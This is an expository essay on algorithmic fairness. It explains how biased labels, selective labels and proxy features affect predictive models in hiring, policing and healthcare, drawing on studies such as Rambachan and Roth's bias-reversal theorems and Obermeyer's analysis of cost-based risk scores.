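On the first account, Bs really are competent less often, and the gap predicts competence because it is more common among Bs. Someone could still object to using the gap for the reasons Hellman and Eidelson give, but not on the grounds that it is inaccurate. On the third account, the certificate might come from a college that the managers happened to attend.

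Jones and colleagues found something similar in simulated data. Group membership affected the label directly in some of their datasets and through proxy features in others. The fairness methods performed similarly on both kinds. This did not surprise Jones and colleagues, because the methods are designed to improve measures that don't depend on how the data arose.

Organisations can choose the strength of the penalty to meet an outside standard, such as the four-fifths rule. That choice is a policy decision about how much disparity to accept. It may be a good decision, but it isn't evidence about which features indicate competence.

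### The old decisions still determine importance

A critic of biased labels will object that the penalty corrects only half of the score, because the other half, importance, still comes from the managers' decisions. The penalty is useful only because those labels are wrong, and it does not correct them. If the firm could measure competence, the career gap would have an importance of zero and the certificate 0.4, and no penalty would be necessary.

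Zafar and colleagues accept part of this. They assume that biased labels still contain some information about the truth, and say that learning from them would otherwise be pointless. On that assumption, penalising group association is a rough way to discount the part of the label that reflects prejudice.

Khodadadian and colleagues' accuracy score does better than a plain correlation because it takes group membership into account. Within each group, the career gap did not predict whom the managers hired, so its accuracy score is exactly zero even though the labels are biased, and any positive α removes the feature. This works because the managers rejected Bs for being Bs. If they had rejected only those competent Bs who had career gaps, the gap would predict hiring within group B, and its accuracy score would be positive.

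### Relevant features may correlate with group

The penalty also falls on features that matter to the job. If k is above 0.52, the firm can use neither the certificate nor the career gap. Suppose it then fills 1,000 places at random. It will hire about 500 competent people, about 250 of them Bs. If it had hired the 1,000 certificate holders instead, 700 would have been competent, including 450 Bs. The penalty therefore leads the firm to hire about 200 fewer competent people, all of them Bs, the group it was meant to protect.

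This happens because the score uses the size of the correlation and ignores its direction. The certificate is more common among Bs and counts in an applicant's favour, so using it helps Bs. An analyst could penalise only the features that worsen the disadvantaged group's position. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) describes a related tool, which removes or scrambles a feature to measure how much it contributes to the model's bias, just as older methods measure its contribution to accuracy. On real data, the tool identified some features that were relevant and unbiased, which implies that choosing features well can sometimes improve both fairness and accuracy.

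Neither remedy helps with a relevant feature that favours the advantaged group. Khodadadian and colleagues address this by excusing a feature if it reveals nothing about group membership among people with the same label. That makes sense when the label is accurate, but people with the same label may not be alike if it is biased. A third of the Bs whom the hypothetical managers rejected were competent, while none of the rejected As were. A genuine sign of competence would therefore be more common among rejected Bs than rejected As, and would seem to reveal group membership.

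### Removing all group information forces demographic parity

If some group information in the features is bad, it might seem best to remove all of it. This has a consequence that no choice of weights can avoid. Suppose an analyst changes the features until they are statistically independent of group membership. A model's prediction depends only on the features it receives, so the prediction must be independent of group membership too:

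P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B)

Demographic parity requires that each group be selected at the same rate. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes two known flaws in this condition. A model can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the rates match. And if the label correlates with group membership, a perfectly accurate model violates it.

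How much that second flaw matters depends on whether the correlation is real. The firm in an earlier example had 50 jobs and 100 applicants from each group, with 34 potential top performers among the As and 16 among the Bs. Demographic parity would require it to hire 25 from each group, so at most 41 of its recruits could be top performers. In the career-gap example, As and Bs are equally competent, so a perfect model would satisfy demographic parity without losing accuracy. But the managers hired 50 per cent of As and 25 per cent of Bs, so parity will appear to reduce accuracy a lot if the analyst trusts their decisions. Zafar and colleagues likewise think equal selection rates are a suitable goal when past decisions were biased, but a potentially misleading one when the analyst knows which decisions were right.

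Removing only some of the group information trades fairness for predictive power in a measurable way. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that features can keep predictive power only in proportion to the unfairness they allow, and that the unfairness needed for a given amount of predictive power rises with the difference between the groups' base rates, meaning how common the label is in each group. Suppose, for example, that 80 per cent of the people a firm hired and 30 per cent of those it rejected have some feature, and that these figures are the same for As and Bs. The feature's predictive signal is then 50 percentage points. If the firm hired 50 per cent of As and 25 per cent of Bs, 55 per cent of As will have the feature but only 42.5 per cent of Bs. That difference of 12.5 points equals the signal multiplied by the difference in hiring rates, 0.5 × 0.25.

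Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied methods that aim for equal rates across groups and, like Zafar's, use group membership in training but not in decisions. They found that if other features correlate with group membership, these methods still treat the groups differently, but indirectly. The methods also discriminate between members of the same group, and generally lose more accuracy than necessary for the parity they achieve.

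*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how a model may raise the selection rate for women by giving weight to an irrelevant proxy such as hair length. The model may also favour applicants in academic subfields that more women have chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning. A method meant to help women can then disadvantage a woman who works in machine learning and benefit a long-haired man. Lipton and colleagues note that openly treating groups differently would also achieve equal selection rates, but the law on cutoffs shows that employers often do not have that option.

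A supporter of correlation penalties can reply that a moderate penalty moves decisions toward demographic parity without requiring it. That is a fair answer, but the analyst still faces the problem of choosing k.

### A weak average correlation can hide revealing values

Simple correlation can miss proxies that identify only a few people, so a penalty based on it would barely affect those proxies. In a 2026 paper, Sharma proposes a test for such proxies and a way to adjust the features that fail it. Upstart, the online lender that employs Sharma, funded the research, has a commercial interest in the methods and has applied for patents on some of them.

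The test divides a feature's values into regions, such as ten bands with equal numbers of people, and finds the share of group members in each. The feature counts as a proxy if the highest share reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is the strength of evidence the analyst requires. If B is 19, a region must be at least 19 times as common among group members as among other people. T is then 95 per cent for a group that makes up half of the population, and about 83 per cent for one that makes up 20 per cent. Sharma adjusts the threshold because a fixed one would be unfair to small groups. With a fixed threshold of 95 per cent, a feature would need evidence of strength 614 to count as a proxy for a group that makes up 3 per cent of the population, but less than 5 for a group that makes up 80 per cent.

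In simulated data, Sharma created a feature with one small pocket of values in which 91 per cent of people belonged to the group, compared with 20 per cent overall, yet the feature's correlation with group membership was 0.02. Averages can mislead in real data too. In a well-known set of American census records, being born in the United States has more mutual information with being Asian or Pacific Islander than being born in China, India or Vietnam does. The test picked out the three Asian countries instead.

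Lenders usually drop a feature that they have identified as a proxy. Sharma would rather alter it. The length of someone's credit history, for example, helps to predict repayment but can also reveal old age. A lender could cap the longest histories at some maximum, which would hide the oldest applicants among many others and keep most of the information. Sharma's method automates this idea. It adds a correction to each person's value:

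adjusted feature = original feature + g(the person's other features)

A program learns the function g by jointly minimising the highest concentration of group members in any region and the size of the corrections. It needs data on people's groups only while it learns.

Sharma tested this on census data from California, using education and other features to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. People in the census category "some other race" made up 12 per cent of the population but 29 per cent of those with the least education. Including education raised the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, by about 0.010. One version of the adjusted feature reduced the group's highest concentration from 29 to 16 per cent and kept about three-quarters of that gain. Adding random noise to the feature also reduced the concentration, but lowered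 accuracy much more for the same reduction.

The test doesn't use the labels, so biased decisions can't affect which features it flags. They can still affect what the adjustment preserves, because Sharma judges an adjusted feature by how well it predicts the recorded label. Sharma leaves the choice of the threshold B to the organisation, based on its position and expertise. In the hiring example, 80 per cent of applicants with a career gap belong to group B, which is evidence of strength 4, and 70 per cent of certificate holders do, which is evidence of strength 2.3. If the threshold is 3, the gap counts as a proxy and the certificate doesn't, but if it is 5, neither does.

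Sharma acknowledges that features can also be stronger evidence of group membership together than separately. Of the 620 applicants who have both a career gap and a certificate, 560 are Bs. That is 90 per cent, or evidence of strength 9.3, so the pair would exceed a limit of 5 even though neither feature does so alone. For such combinations, Sharma recommends that lenders also compare outcomes between groups.

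## Whether the label records a decision or an outcome

Correlation penalties are meant to reduce the prejudice that a model learns from past decisions, but models don't always learn it. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom*, prove that prejudiced decisions can instead produce a model that favours the group the decision-makers were prejudiced against. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the model's label records the decision itself or an outcome observed afterwards.

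### Outcomes known only for selected people

Police learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if they search them. A bank sees repayments only from people it lent to, and a college sees grades only from students it admitted. Such data have selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have missed the court date or committed another crime, which are the outcomes risk scores are supposed to predict.

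An analyst who wants to predict contraband from police records can deal with the missing outcomes in three ways:

- train the model only on people the police searched, with contraband as the label
- train it on everyone the police stopped, with the search as the label
- train it on everyone, with contraband as the label, and count people the police didn't search as carrying nothing.

### How prejudiced searches can produce a lenient model

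In Rambachan and Roth's model, an officer sees some facts that go into the records, such as a pedestrian's age and the time and place of the stop (X), and race (R, which is 1 for black pedestrians and 0 for white ones). The officer also notices things that the records leave out, such as nervous behaviour (U). The officer searches the pedestrian if

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

The left-hand side is the probability of contraband given everything the officer sees. An unprejudiced officer searches whenever this probability is at least c, the cost of a search relative to the value of a find. The bias term τ measures prejudice. The larger τ is, the less suspicion the officer needs before searching a black pedestrian.

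Suppose the police stop 1,000 black and 1,000 white pedestrians who look identical in the records. In each group, 200 people behave in a way that indicates a 40 per cent chance of contraband, 300 a 20 per cent chance, and 500 a 4 per cent chance. So 160 people in each group, or 16 per cent, carry contraband. If c is 30 per cent, officers search the 200 most suspicious white pedestrians and find contraband on 80. The table shows what happens to black pedestrians as prejudice grows. The last three columns give the probability each kind of model predicts for every black pedestrian.

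| Prejudice (τ) | Searched | Found carrying | Contraband, searched people only | Search, everybody | Contraband, unsearched counted as clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 80 | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| 0.15 | 500 | 140 | 28% | 50% | 14% |
| 0.30 | 1,000 | 160 | 16% | 100% | 16% |

The predictions for white pedestrians stay at the values in the first row, whatever the prejudice.

Theorem 1 concerns the model trained on searched people only. The model predicts a 40 per cent risk for white pedestrians, which is far too high, because officers searched only those who behaved most suspiciously and the model has no data on behaviour. Prejudiced officers also search calmer black pedestrians, most of whom carry nothing, which lowers the predicted risk for all black pedestrians, to 28 per cent at a prejudice of 0.15. If the police then searched everyone with a predicted risk of at least 30 per cent,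 they would search every white pedestrian and no black ones. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

The proof is short. Let μ be the true rate of contraband among people with the same race and recorded features, and let U* be the gap between μ and the probability the officer assigns to a particular person. The model learns

μ + E[U* | U* ≥ c − τR − μ]

More prejudice lowers the cutoff for black pedestrians. This adds people with a smaller U* to the searched group, so the average U* falls or stays the same. In the example, μ is 16 per cent. At a prejudice of 0.15, officers search 200 people with a U* of 24 points and 300 with a U* of 4 points. The average is 12 points, and adding it to μ gives the prediction of 28 per cent.

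The theorem also holds in hiring, where prejudice produces fewer records of the disadvantaged group rather than more. Suppose 1,000 As and 1,000 Bs have the same CV. Interviewers can tell that in each group 200 people have a 90 per cent chance of doing the job well, 300 have a 70 per cent chance and 500 have a 30 per cent chance. They hire any A with at least a 60 per cent chance, and 78 per cent of those 500 recruits do well. They hire Bs only if they have at least an 80 per cent chance, and 90 per cent of those 200 do well. A model trained on the recruits' performance will therefore rank every B above every A.

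Both groups' true average is 54 per cent, so prejudice has made the model's prediction for Bs less accurate as well as more favourable. In the search example, prejudice made the prediction for black pedestrians more accurate. Rambachan and Roth separate these two effects and don't claim that a model which reverses bias is fair. Their result also implies that if a firm sets a lower hiring standard for a disadvantaged group, a model trained on its recruits may be biased against that group.

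A firm may not gain from the reversal. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares a model trained on recruits' qualifications with one trained to copy the managers' choices. The firm makes more money with the first model until the managers' prejudice passes a certain level, after which it makes more by copying them. This may be because, as the hiring example suggests, the harsher the managers are towards Bs, the more exceptional the few Bs they hire will be, and the more the first model will overrate all other Bs.

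### How a model inherits bias

Theorem 2 covers the model that predicts the search itself. Greater prejudice can only add to the number of black pedestrians searched, so the model's prediction for them rises, from 20 to 50 to 100 per cent in the example. Theorem 3 shows the same for the model that counts unsearched people as clean, whose prediction for black pedestrians rises from 8 to 16 per cent. The true rate is 16 per cent for both groups, but the model still predicts 8 per cent for white pedestrians, so it wrongly treats black pedestrians as twice as likely to carry contraband.

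Prejudice affects the first model only by changing who is in the data. In the other two, everyone is in the data, and prejudice changes their labels.

Theorem 2 applies to the firm in the career-gap example, because the firm's model predicted whom the managers would hire. The managers hired nobody incompetent, so the label "hired and competent" is identical to "hired", and switching to it would make no difference.

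### Untested patients counted as healthy

Medical researchers often count people without a test result as free of the disease. Many programs that predict sepsis, for example, define it using laboratory tests, so an untested patient is negative by definition. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) explain in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that this practice is attractive because a model trained only on tested patients may work only for the small share of patients whom doctors test.

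If 10 per cent of patients in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors test a random 80 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other, the records will show rates of 8 and 5 per cent. A model trained on these records that can tell the groups apart will underestimate the second group's risk more. Doctors who trust it may then test that group even less, so the next records will understate its rate further. Patients in this example are harmed by being overlooked, unlike the people in the police example, who were harmed by being searched.

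Chang and colleagues show that unequal testing doesn't always make a model worse for one group than another. If the groups have the same features and the same risk at each value of those features, the model makes the same errors for both, even if doctors test one group less. Rambachan and Roth's third theorem assumes that the model is given each person's race, which lets the bias affect its predictions.

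In simulations, Chang and colleagues gave two groups different average levels of risk and raised the level of risk at which doctors would test patients in one group. Raising it for the higher-risk group widened the gap in how well the model ranked patients in the two groups. Raising it for the lower-risk group made little difference. The gap in AUC stayed at or below 0.01 even when doctors missed nearly all the sick patients in that group, which had fewer cases to miss. These measures reflect only the order of patients, so a model can do well on them and still understate a group's risk.

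The researchers also looked at real testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from a Boston hospital, with 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to get several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove doctors treated equally sick patients differently, but a model trained on data that counts untested patients as healthy would learn from the difference whether or not they did.

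In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), Mullainathan and Obermeyer warned that badly measured health data could lead programs to reproduce and even magnify doctors' mistakes. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019), they used 246,265 emergency visits to investigate whether untested patients were healthy. They trained a model to predict the results of tests for blocked heart arteries, then followed patients whom the model rated high-risk but doctors had not tested. Within 30 days, these patients had serious heart problems at rates well above the thresholds in clinical guidelines, and a third of these events led to death.

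But the study also shows why an analyst can't simply apply a model trained on tested patients to everyone else. Doctors had information that the model lacked, such as how a patient looked and, in many cases, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could add the ECG to the model for some patients, which lowered the predicted risk for 97.5 per cent of them, including all the highest-risk untested patients. The original predictions had been too high, as Rambachan and Roth's reasoning about unrecorded facts implies.

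To avoid guessing the missing test results, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used chance differences in who was on duty, since some staff order more tests than others. Among patients with high predicted risk, those who arrived during the shifts that tested most were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year, a reduction of about a third. This is good evidence that doctors had been leaving sick people untested.

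### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Rambachan and Roth tested their theorems on records from New York's stop-and-frisk program, under which police stopped, questioned and sometimes searched pedestrians. The data cover 2008 to 2013 and include more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only stops that led to a search, so they knew whether each person had been carrying contraband, and only those of black and non-Hispanic white people. They then created prejudice artificially.

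1. They split the searches into two parts and used the first to build a model of the risk of contraband. This model used race, recorded facts such as age, build, time and place, and the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object.
2. In the second part, they "undid" every search in which the predicted risk was below a cutoff, treating those people as if the police had not searched them. They used a lower cutoff for black people, and the difference between the two cutoffs was τ.
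3. They adjusted the cutoffs so that half of the searches always remained, while the share of them that involved black people ranged from 80 to 95 per cent.
4. They trained the three kinds of model on the result, without the officers' stated reasons, which now played the part of the unrecorded facts.

For each model, they counted how many black people were in the half of the population with the highest predicted risk. As prejudice increased, this number fell for the model trained on contraband among searched people and rose for the other two.

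The simulation shows that the theorems' conclusions hold with realistic features and limited data. It can't show that New York's officers behaved as the model assumes, because Rambachan and Roth built prejudice into the data by following that assumption.

### What bias reversal assumes

Rambachan and Roth assume that the outcome is measured without bias. Reversal can fail if officers plant evidence on black pedestrians or ignore what they find on white ones. Arrest records pose a similar problem because they are a distorted measure of offending. In the hiring example, suppose the label is a performance review, and the prejudiced managers give bad reviews to a third of the Bs who do well. Only 60 per cent of B recruits then have a good review, compared with 78 per cent of As, and the model ranks every A above every B. Replacing hiring decisions with performance reviews therefore doesn't guarantee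 bias reversal.

The theorem also requires prejudice to work by shifting the threshold. The interviewers in the example judged Bs as accurately as As but demanded more of them. If they instead couldn't judge Bs at all and hired 200 of them at random, 54 per cent of the B recruits would do well, against 78 per cent of the A recruits, and the model would again favour As. Rambachan and Roth say that stereotypes, or predictions that are noisier for one group, may lead to different conclusions from theirs. The theorem still holds, however, if officers misjudge risk at random, under a condition that normally distributed errors satisfy.

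The reversal occurs only if officers act on information that isn't in the records. If the records contain everything an officer considered, then among people of the same race with the same recorded features, officers search either everyone or no one. In any group they search, the share found carrying contraband is the group's true rate, however prejudiced the officers are. Prejudice then affects only which groups are never searched, and the analyst has to guess the risk for those because they have no recorded outcomes.

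### What importance measures under each label

The choice of label also determines what a feature's importance means. Suppose the records leave out race and officers have a prejudice of 0.15. Black people make up 80 per cent of pedestrians from a northern district and 20 per cent of those from a southern one, but district is unrelated to who carries contraband. Suppose also that 35 per cent of people outside a certain nightclub carry contraband, however they behave. The table shows how many percentage points each feature adds to a model's prediction. For the club, it compares white pedestrians there with white pedestrians elsewhere.

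| Label and training data | Northern district instead of southern | Outside the club |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, searched people only | −6 | −5 |
| Search, everybody | +18 | +80 |
| Contraband, unsearched counted as clean | +4 | +27 |
| True effect on carrying contraband | 0 | +19 |

All three models give weight to the district, although it is irrelevant. The two that inherit bias count it against people from the north, and the one that reverses bias counts it in their favour. The model trained on searches also makes a serious error about the club. Officers search everyone standing outside the club, but elsewhere they search white pedestrians only if they behave very suspiciously. Among the people searched, standing outside the club therefore looks like a sign of innocence.

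An accurate outcome label can also hide a useful feature completely. The career-gap firm's managers hired only competent people, so a model trained to predict competence among its recruits would have no variation to learn from. It would correctly give career gaps no importance, but it would also give none to the professional certificate, which does indicate competence.

Leaving out race makes it harder to say who benefits from a reversal. Rambachan and Roth point out that the theorem still applies if the other features identify race perfectly. Otherwise, the benefit may go to people outside the group that faced prejudice. Suppose prejudice leads officers to search more of the few black people in a mostly white area. Those searches find little, so the model lowers its estimate for the area, and most of the people who benefit are white.

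A feature's effect can reverse even when past decisions involved no prejudice. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied programs that read ECGs to detect blocked heart arteries. Only an invasive test can confirm a blockage, and doctors may order it because of an abnormal ECG or other signs, such as symptoms or a blood test. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets the test only if the other signs are worrying, so tested patients with normal ECGs may often have a blockage. A program trained on tested patients can therefore learn to treat a normal ECG as a sign of blockage.

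Schubert and colleagues trained three programs on tested patients to predict who would need an artery reopened or bypassed. The programs had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients. When used to predict serious heart problems in the next 30 days among untested patients, they had AUCs of 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing. The change of outcome might explain some of the drop, but a program trained to recognise completely blocked arteries, which ECGs often reveal, had an AUC of 0.71 for the same outcome in the same untested patients. One trained on unstable angina, which may leave no trace on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.31. Of the tenth of untested patients it scored lowest, 34.3 per cent had serious heart problems, compared with 5.7 per cent of the tenth it scored highest.

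A common remedy is to give extra weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. In Schubert and colleagues' simulations, the reversal persisted when the weights depended only on the model's inputs. Weights that also used the information that had led doctors to test did prevent it, but an analyst can't calculate those weights if the records omit that information.

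## When a predictive feature makes a model worse at its real task

Using every available feature is a mistake if one of them improves predictions of the recorded label but worsens predictions of the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that this can happen and gave a condition under which it always happens.

### Two people with the same arrest record

Mayson's observation that an arrest record is less informative about people whom the police arrest readily also applies to neighbourhoods. Two people may have identical arrest records when only one of them lives in a heavily policed area. If where people live has little effect on how often they break the law, the person in the heavily policed area probably committed fewer offences to build up the same record, and will probably offend less in future. But a model trained on arrests will give that person the higher risk score, because the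 police there will go on making more arrests.

An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Two districts each have 1,000 residents, including 400 frequent offenders. Every year the police in the first district arrest 80 per cent of the frequent offenders and 30 per cent of the other residents. In the second district they arrest 30 per cent and 5 per cent respectively.

| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
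|---|---|---|
| Arrested last year | 500 (320 frequent offenders) | 150 (120 frequent offenders) |
| Frequent offenders among those arrested | 64% | 80% |
| Frequent offenders among those not arrested | 16% | 33% |
| Chance of arrest this year, if arrested last year | 62% | 25% |
| Chance of arrest this year, if not arrested last year | 38% | 13% |

The city can supervise 650 people and wants to reach frequent offenders. A model that uses only last year's arrests picks the 650 people who were arrested, and 440 of them are frequent offenders. A model that also uses the district predicts arrests better, but it reaches only about 344 frequent offenders. It picks the 500 people arrested in the heavily policed district and 150 others from that district who were not arrested. It leaves out everyone arrested in the lightly policed district, though four in five of them are frequent offenders.

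District alone does not predict offending, since each district has 400 frequent offenders. District and offending are related only among people with the same record, because both influence the record. Statisticians call such a variable a collider. If two people have the same record, the one who faced more policing probably committed fewer offences.

### The exclusion theorem

Let X stand for the features already in a model and Z for the feature in dispute. The smaller model predicts the label from X alone, f(X) = E[Y' | X], and the larger one uses both, f(X, Z) = E[Y' | X, Z]. Theorem 1 compares their average squared errors in predicting the target Y:

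error of larger model − error of smaller model = { E[Var(Y' | X)] − E[Var(Y' | X, Z)] } − 2 E[Cov( f(X, Z), Y | X )]

The part in curly brackets is the amount by which Z improves predictions of the label, which is never negative and here counts against the larger model. The last term measures whether the larger model's predictions rise and fall with the target among people with the same X. If they don't, or if they move opposite to it, the smaller model predicts the target better whenever the two models differ.

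A corollary gives a simpler test for a single feature. It assumes that the larger model is linear in Z:

f(X, Z) = g(X) + cZ

An extra unit of Z then changes everyone's prediction by the same amount, c. In that case, an analyst should leave Z out if, given the other features, Z is uncorrelated with the target or its correlations with the label and the target have opposite signs.

The linearity condition holds when the label and the features follow a joint normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. Without this condition, one overall correlation can misdescribe what a feature does. For example, a feature might raise predictions for young people and lower them for old people, and the two effects could cancel out. The districts above don't meet the condition exactly, because living in the heavily policed one adds 37 percentage points to the predicted chance of arrest for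 people with a record and 25 for people without. But Theorem 1 still applies, because in both groups the model's predictions are higher in the heavily policed district and the share of frequent offenders is lower.

The formula also shows why random errors in the label don't cause this harm. When the errors are random, the covariance term is as large as the term in curly brackets. The formula subtracts the covariance term twice, so the larger model is better at the real task by the full improvement in predicting the label.

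A feature makes the model worse if the signs are opposite, but it can also do so when they agree. The formula implies that adding Z helps only if, on average, the target changes more than half as much as the prediction. For example, suppose the firm's model already uses the professional certificate, and the firm is considering adding the career gap. Among certificate holders, those with a career gap were 27 percentage points less likely to be hired but only 10 points less likely to be competent. Among everyone else, the differences were 15 and 10 points. Both signs are negative, so the corollary doesn't apply. But on average, competence changes slightly less than half as much as the prediction, so the firm would estimate competence a little more accurately without the career gap.

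### Arrest as a measure of offending

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also describe policing with a set of linear equations. In these, α is the effect of a neighbourhood's policing on arrests, β is its link with criminal behaviour, γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests, and δ measures how far a person's behaviour persists over time. If β is zero, the covariance between neighbourhood and future behaviour, among people with the same past arrests, is

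−αγδ

This is negative as long as policing affects arrests, behaviour affects arrests and behaviour persists. With all three set to 0.4, as in the paper's simulation, it is −0.064, while the covariance between neighbourhood and future arrests is +0.31.

Neighbourhood may well have some link with crime, so it matters how large β can be before the larger model becomes better. With the same settings, the two signs are opposite only while β is below about 0.09. But the larger model is better only when the target moves more than half as far as the prediction, so the smaller model remains better until β reaches about 0.38. Neighbourhood can therefore have a moderate correlation with offending and still make the predictions worse.

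To try the idea on real records, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The smaller model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. The larger model also used whether the arrest had happened in a police district with disproportionately many arrests. The rearrests were real, but nobody knew who had actually committed further crimes, so the researchers simulated this with the formula

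log-odds of a new offence = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ

Here Z is 1 for an arrest in a high-policing district and 0 otherwise, and ρ is an assumption about how such districts relate to offending among people of the same age and record. Under this formula, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43 per cent chance of reoffending if the latest arrest was elsewhere. If that arrest was in a high-policing district, the chance is 21 per cent when ρ is −1 and 67 per cent when ρ is +1.

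The researchers tried values of ρ from −2 to 2 and measured how well each model ranked people by simulated offending. The smaller model did better whenever ρ was negative, and the larger one did better once ρ was sufficiently positive. These results show what someone has to believe about ρ to include or exclude location, but they aren't evidence for either belief. If neighbourhood has little to do with behaviour, the argument about two people with the same record is a reason to expect a negative ρ. Someone who thinks the police concentrate on districts where people really offend more could reasonably expect a positive one.

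Evidence from outside the arrest records can narrow the range. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of speeding that used mobile phone movement to estimate how fast people drove. The number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after the study accounted for driving speed.

For other crimes, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, used two national surveys. One asks people about their own drug use and drunk driving, and the other asks victims about crimes against them and whether an arrest followed. From these, the researchers estimated how often an offence leads to arrest for people of each race, sex and age group, and then calculated

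offences = arrests ÷ arrest rate

A group with 30 arrests has committed about 300 offences if a tenth of its offences lead to arrest, and about 600 if a twentieth do.

Zilka and colleagues applied this to arrest records from Harris County, Texas. They first compared Black and white people of the same sex, with similar ages and arrest records. Four risk scores now in use rated the Black people higher by only 0.5% to 2.8% of each score's range. The researchers then added to people's records a share of the estimated offences that had not led to arrest, and matched people on this fuller history. The gap grew to between 4.5% and 11%. As in the example of the two districts, if the police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, two people from different groups with equal arrest records have not behaved equally, and a comparison based on arrests hides the difference.

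These figures are rough because the surveys are national while the records come from one county, and because the researchers had to assume which people had committed the unrecorded offences. They call identifying those people essentially impossible, but their method only needs each group's totals to be about right.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues preferred arrests for violent crime because their racial make-up roughly matches victims' reports. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, point out that this match does not show that every violent offence is equally likely to lead to an arrest. They find that the likelihood varies with the characteristics of the offence, including the offender's race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, go further and say there are no reliable quantitative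 data on who commits crimes. That is fair of individual records, but Zilka and colleagues' surveys provide some information about groups.

### Medical costs as a measure of need

Health care is a better test because hospitals record illness as well as spending. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. To choose the patients, they often use commercial software that predicts how much each person's care will cost in the coming year. The industry estimates that tools of this general kind score about 200 million people a year.

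Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Their data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients at a given score also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function.

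The program did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with mid-range scores, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poor transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, a program that predicts costs correctly will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

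The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The researchers then trained three new models, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model rated highest.

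| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model best predicts what its own label measures, but the differences in accuracy are fairly small. The share of Black patients, by contrast, nearly doubles from the first row to the last. An analyst who compared the models only on costs would choose the first model and see no sign of a problem.

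The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758, with the same features.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues kept the biased label and changed the features instead. They used data from Obermeyer and colleagues, who had released artificial values resembling the real ones to protect patients' privacy. They built two models to predict future medical costs. One used 150 features. The other used only the 128 that described the patient's current health, leaving out past medical costs and demographic facts such as age, sex and race. They then checked how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

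The smaller model found more of these high-need patients than the larger one at every programme size tested, and enrolled more Black patients. Past spending probably explains part of this. If two people are equally ill and one has spent more, the difference may reflect easier access to care, which will also raise that person's future costs. But higher past spending can also be a sign that an illness is more severe than the other records suggest. The researchers removed all 22 features together, so the comparison does not show which of them made the larger model worse, and some, such as age, might have been worth keeping.

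A hospital that can count chronic conditions would do better to predict them directly, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Comparing features is more useful to an organisation that cannot get a better label.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, used the same artificial data to examine race by itself. They first predicted costs without race and found that white patients cost more than Black patients with the same score. An analyst who trusted the label might see this as unfair to white patients and add race to correct it. When the researchers added race, Black and white patients at the cutoff for referral to a doctor had equal costs, but the gap in chronic conditions widened. Adding race had lowered Black patients' scores because they cost less than equally ill white patients.

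The opposite happened with diabetes risk, where leaving out race led to missed cases among Asian patients. The diabetes label was close to the illness itself, whereas the label here was money. So whether including race helps or harms patients depends partly on the label, even if race improves the model's measured accuracy in both cases.

### Finding out about a target nobody recorded

To apply the corollary, an analyst needs the feature's correlations with the label and with the target. The analyst can calculate only the first from the data, because the data don't contain the target. If they did, the analyst could train the model on the target and would not need the corollary.

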